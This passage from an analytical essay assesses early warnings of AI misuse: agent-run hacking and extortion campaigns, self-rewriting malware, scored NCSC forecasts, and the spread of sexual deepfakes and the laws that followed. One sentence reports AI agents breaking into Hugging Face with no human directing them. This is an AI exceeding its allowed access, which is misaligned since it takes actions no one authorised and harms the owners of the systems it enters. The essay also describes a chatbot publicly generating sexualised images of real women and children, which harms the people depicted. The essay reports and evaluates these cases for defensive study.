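The warning with the longest lead time was the least useful. OpenAI's February 2024 report gave readers 18 months to prepare but no particular reason to expect an extortion campaign run by an agent. The August 2025 case was a much clearer sign, but it gave three weeks' warning, and GTG-1002 was probably already at work during that time. More specific signals left less time to prepare, a trade-off that Pistillo and Stix's zones of precursor capabilities would lead us to expect.

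Tests could have filled some of this gap. Anthropic said in its November 2025 report that evaluations had shown hacking abilities doubling in six months. A defender who combined that trend with the January finding that state-backed groups were already using AI at many stages of their work would have had a fair reason to prepare for agents before August. But neither source indicated which group would use them first, or when.

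GTG-1002 was more useful as a warning to criminals' later targets than to its own roughly 30 targets. Other companies had up to nine months before the method was common, which is enough time to tighten access to cloud accounts and install updates faster, though perhaps not to replace old systems.

Several of Google's signals have not led to anything more serious so far. PROMPTLOCK, ransomware that writes its own scripts with an AI model, was only a proof of concept. A Chinese-linked espionage group did not get beyond trying to build an agent that could explore a target by itself. In May 2026, Google reported that AI had not produced a breakthrough for anyone running political influence campaigns.

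PROMPTFLUX is harder to classify. In May 2026 Google still described it as an experiment, so the warning about programs that rewrite themselves had not come true. But the Russian espionage group got much the same result by having separate agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. An analyst watching for programs that contact an AI model would have missed this. Measuring how quickly a new version appears after defenders detect the old one would have worked for both methods.

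### Companies reporting on their own platforms

Nearly everything in the table comes from companies that sell AI models, and much of it concerns misuse of their own products. OpenAI judged how much its models helped hackers, and Google did the same for Gemini. Finding that the models helped little suited companies that wanted to show their products were safe. By late 2026 the incentive had partly reversed, since the same companies also sell AI for defence. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) appears on a page that promotes a Google security product.

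The findings are more modest than that headline. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said that attackers were still mostly targeting known flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale". Some of the AI-written exploits failed, and Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had successfully attacked. Mancini (2026) reports in The Hill that Google put the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved.

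Descriptions of autonomy also vary with the point being made. In August 2025, Klein said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" in the extortion case. Three months later, Anthropic wrote that humans "were very much still in the loop" in the earlier operations, because it wanted to show how much further GTG-1002 had gone. Both statements can be true, because one person can direct an operation that a model executes. But a reader who compared only the headlines could have concluded each time that AI had just become fully autonomous. Counting human decisions per attack, as Anthropic did for GTG-1002, would make later cases easier to compare.

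Counting published cases doesn't measure growth either. Anthropic states that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A company that always publishes its most striking cases will seem to find worse misuse every year as long as the extremes get worse, even if the typical case doesn't change.

Some of the evidence deserves more weight because it comes from outside the providers' own records. Ukraine's computer emergency team reported PROMPTSTEAL under another name, and Microsoft independently described how the Russian group attacked hotel guests. The server with exploit_agent is good evidence of what its operator was doing because it held both the tools and the stolen data. Google's grounds for attributing the zero-day exploit to AI are weaker. They include textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity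 score, which suggest that a language model was used but don't show how much it contributed to the discovery.

Disputed cloud bills could provide another check. Google found that criminals were breaking into companies' cloud accounts to run AI systems at the owners' expense. This cost some victims more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total. Cloud companies could publish the yearly total of these disputed charges, which would depend much less on an investigator's judgement than a case study does.

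### Scoring Britain's forecasts

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, is a better subject for scoring because it makes dated forecasts and has no AI model to sell. It published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. Both use fixed terms for probability, which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines as percentages. "Unlikely" means about 25–35%, "highly likely" 80–90%, and "almost certain" at least 95%.

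Readers may not take "realistic possibility" to mean 40–50%, its official meaning. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, found in a quiz that people disagreed more about this phrase than about any other he tested. Forecasters should be scored on the official meaning, but their warnings may still fail if officials misread them.

The table uses the middle of each range and covers five forecasts that are clear enough to score, at least roughly.

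| Forecast | Probability | Outcome by early December 2026 | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: advanced uses of AI in hacking appear before 2025 | 30% | No known case | 0.09 |
| 2024: sophisticated uses stay restricted to experts with resources and good training data | 85% | Probably wrong by August 2025 | 0.72 |
| 2025: AI tools increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes | 97.5% | Right | 0.00 |
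| 2025: skilled attackers use AI to automate evasion and work at scale | 85% | Right | 0.02 |
| 2025: someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | 30% | Not by a threat actor, so far | 0.09 |

The average score is 0.19, somewhat better than the 0.25 that anyone could get by always saying 50%. Most of the penalty comes from counting the second forecast as wrong, which is open to dispute because the NCSC gives two periods for it. The main findings cover the two years to January 2026, but a later paragraph limits the claim "to 2025". Over the shorter period the forecast was right, and the average falls to 0.05. Over the longer one, the extortion case is evidence against it, because one person with a commercial model did what the NCSC expected only well-resourced groups to do. Neither that criminal nor GTG-1002 needed training data, because Anthropic had already trained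 the model.

The last forecast is also debatable. The NCSC wrote that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop", and they did in every misuse case described here. But in July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any human attacker telling them to. If that counts as a fully automated advanced attack, the squared gap rises to 0.49 and the average to 0.27, slightly worse than always saying 50%. Not counting it seems fairer, because the NCSC was forecasting what attackers would do. Still, the incident shows that the technical obstacle was disappearing sooner than "unlikely to 2027" suggested. The forecast period also has not ended, and "to 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of that year.

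The average can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.27, because there are only five forecasts and two of the outcomes are arguable. The individual forecasts are more informative. The NCSC predicted what attackers would do with AI better than it predicted who would be able to do it. It made a similar mistake about zero-days in 2025, when it expected the gains to go to skilled groups that could adapt or build their own AI systems, but a year later students were using Claude to search for zero-days.

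Some of the NCSC's forecasts cannot be scored. In 2024 it thought AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, and in its annual review later that year, NCSC (2024) wrote that criminals were using AI to do this. But the NCSC was judging its own forecast, and nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI. The 2024 forecast also included a table of how much AI would help each kind of attacker, without probabilities. For lateral movement, it expected minimal uplift for capable attackers and none for novices. The forecast for capable attackers looks too low after GTG-1002, although few of the hackers in Anthropic's study of banned accounts used Claude for that step. Whether the forecast for novices was right depends on the unresolved argument over whether AI helps beginners.

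### Two older lists

Two well-known earlier studies gave no probabilities, so they can only be checked more loosely. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors published in February 2018, considered what might be plausible within five years. They expected AI to make labour-intensive attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out against more targets. This describes the dating apps of 2026 well, but those came three years after the period ended. Faked voices arrived sooner, and in March 2019 criminals reportedly used one to persuade the head of a British energy company to transfer about €220,000. They also imagined a cleaning robot carrying a bomb into a government ministry, and nothing like that seems to have happened.

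*AI-enabled future crime* (2020), by Caldwell and colleagues at University College London, describes a workshop where 31 people from universities, government and industry ranked 20 crimes that AI might assist over the next 15 years. They considered each crime's harm to victims, profit to criminals, achievability and how hard it would be to stop. Fake audio and video ranked highest, and other high concerns included tailored phishing and the use of driverless vehicles as weapons. Fakes and tailored phishing have since become common, but attacks with driverless vehicles have not. The participants rated AI-driven hacking a medium concern, which now looks too low, though the 15-year period runs until about 2035.

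They put AI-assisted stalking, a category that also covered domestic abuse, in the lowest group. They agreed that such crimes can be extremely damaging but rated the harm as low because each one targets a single person and seemed impossible to scale up. Sexual deepfakes show the flaw in that reasoning, since a tool that targets one person per image can still be used against millions of people.

### Sexual deepfakes, seen early

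Early warning of sexual deepfakes did not require prediction, because they appeared in public before the tools to make them were easy to use. In late 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which AI had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Samantha Cole reported on them for the technology site Motherboard that December. Within weeks, another user had released an app that let people without programming skills make such videos. Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in February 2018, but the software was already circulating.

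The first widely cited count came in 2019 from Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that developed tools to detect fake video. It found 14,678 deepfake videos online, nearly twice as many as about seven months before, and 96% were pornographic. All the people in the pornographic videos it analysed were women. Four websites devoted to deepfake pornography had received more than 134 million views. Deeptrace had a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem, but its figures had most of what an early warning needs: a count repeated with the same method, a clear harm and a known group of victims.

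The most important later change was that the victims were no longer mainly celebrities. Early tools needed many pictures of a person's face, which made celebrities the easiest targets. In June 2019, an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, which produced a fake nude from one photo of a clothed woman. He withdrew it within days, but copies spread. By 2020, a similar tool on the messaging service Telegram had produced fake nudes of more than 100,000 women, many of them private individuals, according to Sensity (formerly Deeptrace). The first videos were a lagging indicator for the actresses targeted in 2017, but they were a leading indicator, by two or three years, for anyone with a photo online.

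AI-generated sexual images of children came next. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to have it removed, reported in October 2023 that users of a single dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 of them illegal under British law. The IWF also identified 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Even if it searched harder in 2025, that could hardly explain a 260-fold rise.

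Then a large company made the technique available to everyone on a social network. From late December 2025, users of X replied to women's photos by asking Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. At that rate, Grok would have produced more images in 80 minutes than the number of deepfake videos Deeptrace found on the whole internet in 2019. The Center did not examine the users' requests, so some of the images may show invented people or people who had consented.

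X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and announced a few days later that it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. Once governments demanded restrictions, the company could introduce them within about two weeks. Warnings had been published for eight years, so it also had time to introduce restrictions before launching the feature.

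### Laws that came late

Some US states reacted quickly, but national laws took much longer. In July 2019, Virginia extended its law on sharing intimate images to cover faked ones, and California gave victims a right to sue soon afterwards.

| Date | Measure | Time since December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Virginia makes it a crime to share faked intimate images | 1½ years |
| January 2024 | England and Wales make sharing them a crime | 6 years |
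| May 2025 | The federal Take It Down Act makes publishing them a crime across the United States | 7½ years |
| February 2026 | England and Wales make creating them a crime | 8 years |
| May 2026 | American platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | 8½ years |
| June 2027 | Deadline for EU countries to make sharing them a crime | 9½ years |

The Grok scandal seems to have sped up the British measure of February 2026. Parliament had created the offence in June 2025, but the government had not yet brought it into force when the images began to spread.

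Earlier laws would not have prevented everything. Realistic fake images of child abuse have been illegal in Britain since the 1990s, well before AI could make them, yet the IWF's figures still rose. Many offenders are anonymous or abroad, and anyone can make such images with an open-weight model. An early law would probably have done more against businesses such as the apps that advertised openly and the websites that hosted the videos, because courts could reach their owners.

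### What the two cases have in common, and what they don't

In hacking, people disagreed about whether the signal would grow. When Google found productivity gains in January 2025, a sensible reader could have expected agents within a year or within five. Better evidence and forecasts with probabilities would have helped, because the right amount to spend on defences depended on how soon agents would arrive.

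Uncertainty was a much weaker excuse for delay on sexual deepfakes. By 2019 the harm was under way, so the probability in the basic rule for decisions was already 1. Governments could reasonably argue about how much harm a measure would prevent and what drawbacks it would have. American legislators worried about free speech, and no single country could control websites hosted elsewhere. But asking a platform to remove a reported image is a fairly small burden, and a delay of eight years is hard to explain unless decision-makers also put a low value on the loss.

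Some evidence suggests that they did. A US House committee's hearing on deepfakes in June 2019 focused mostly on national security, as did its title, although nearly all known deepfakes were pornographic. The members did hear what the harm was like from the law professor Danielle Citron, who told them about Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist whom strangers had tried to silence with a fake pornographic video. Some methods for measuring risk, including the London workshop's ranking and SaferAI's dollar-based models, had the same blind spot.

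Victims of hacking have more influence than victims of sexual deepfakes. Companies and governments pay for threat reports, employ security staff and can contact ministers directly. Within two months of Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, the White House had issued an order on AI and software flaws. Comparing this with the response to deepfakes is slightly unfair, since a president can sign an order with voluntary measures much faster than a legislature can create a crime. But nobody was paying for a quarterly report on fake nudes in schools, and the early counts came from a start-up and a charity.

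A regular survey would have cost little. From 2018, a national statistics office could have asked a few thousand people every year whether anyone had made a sexual fake of them, and how it had affected their work, schooling and health. Governments could then have estimated the harm and tracked how it changed over time. The survey would also have reached victims who never go to the police.
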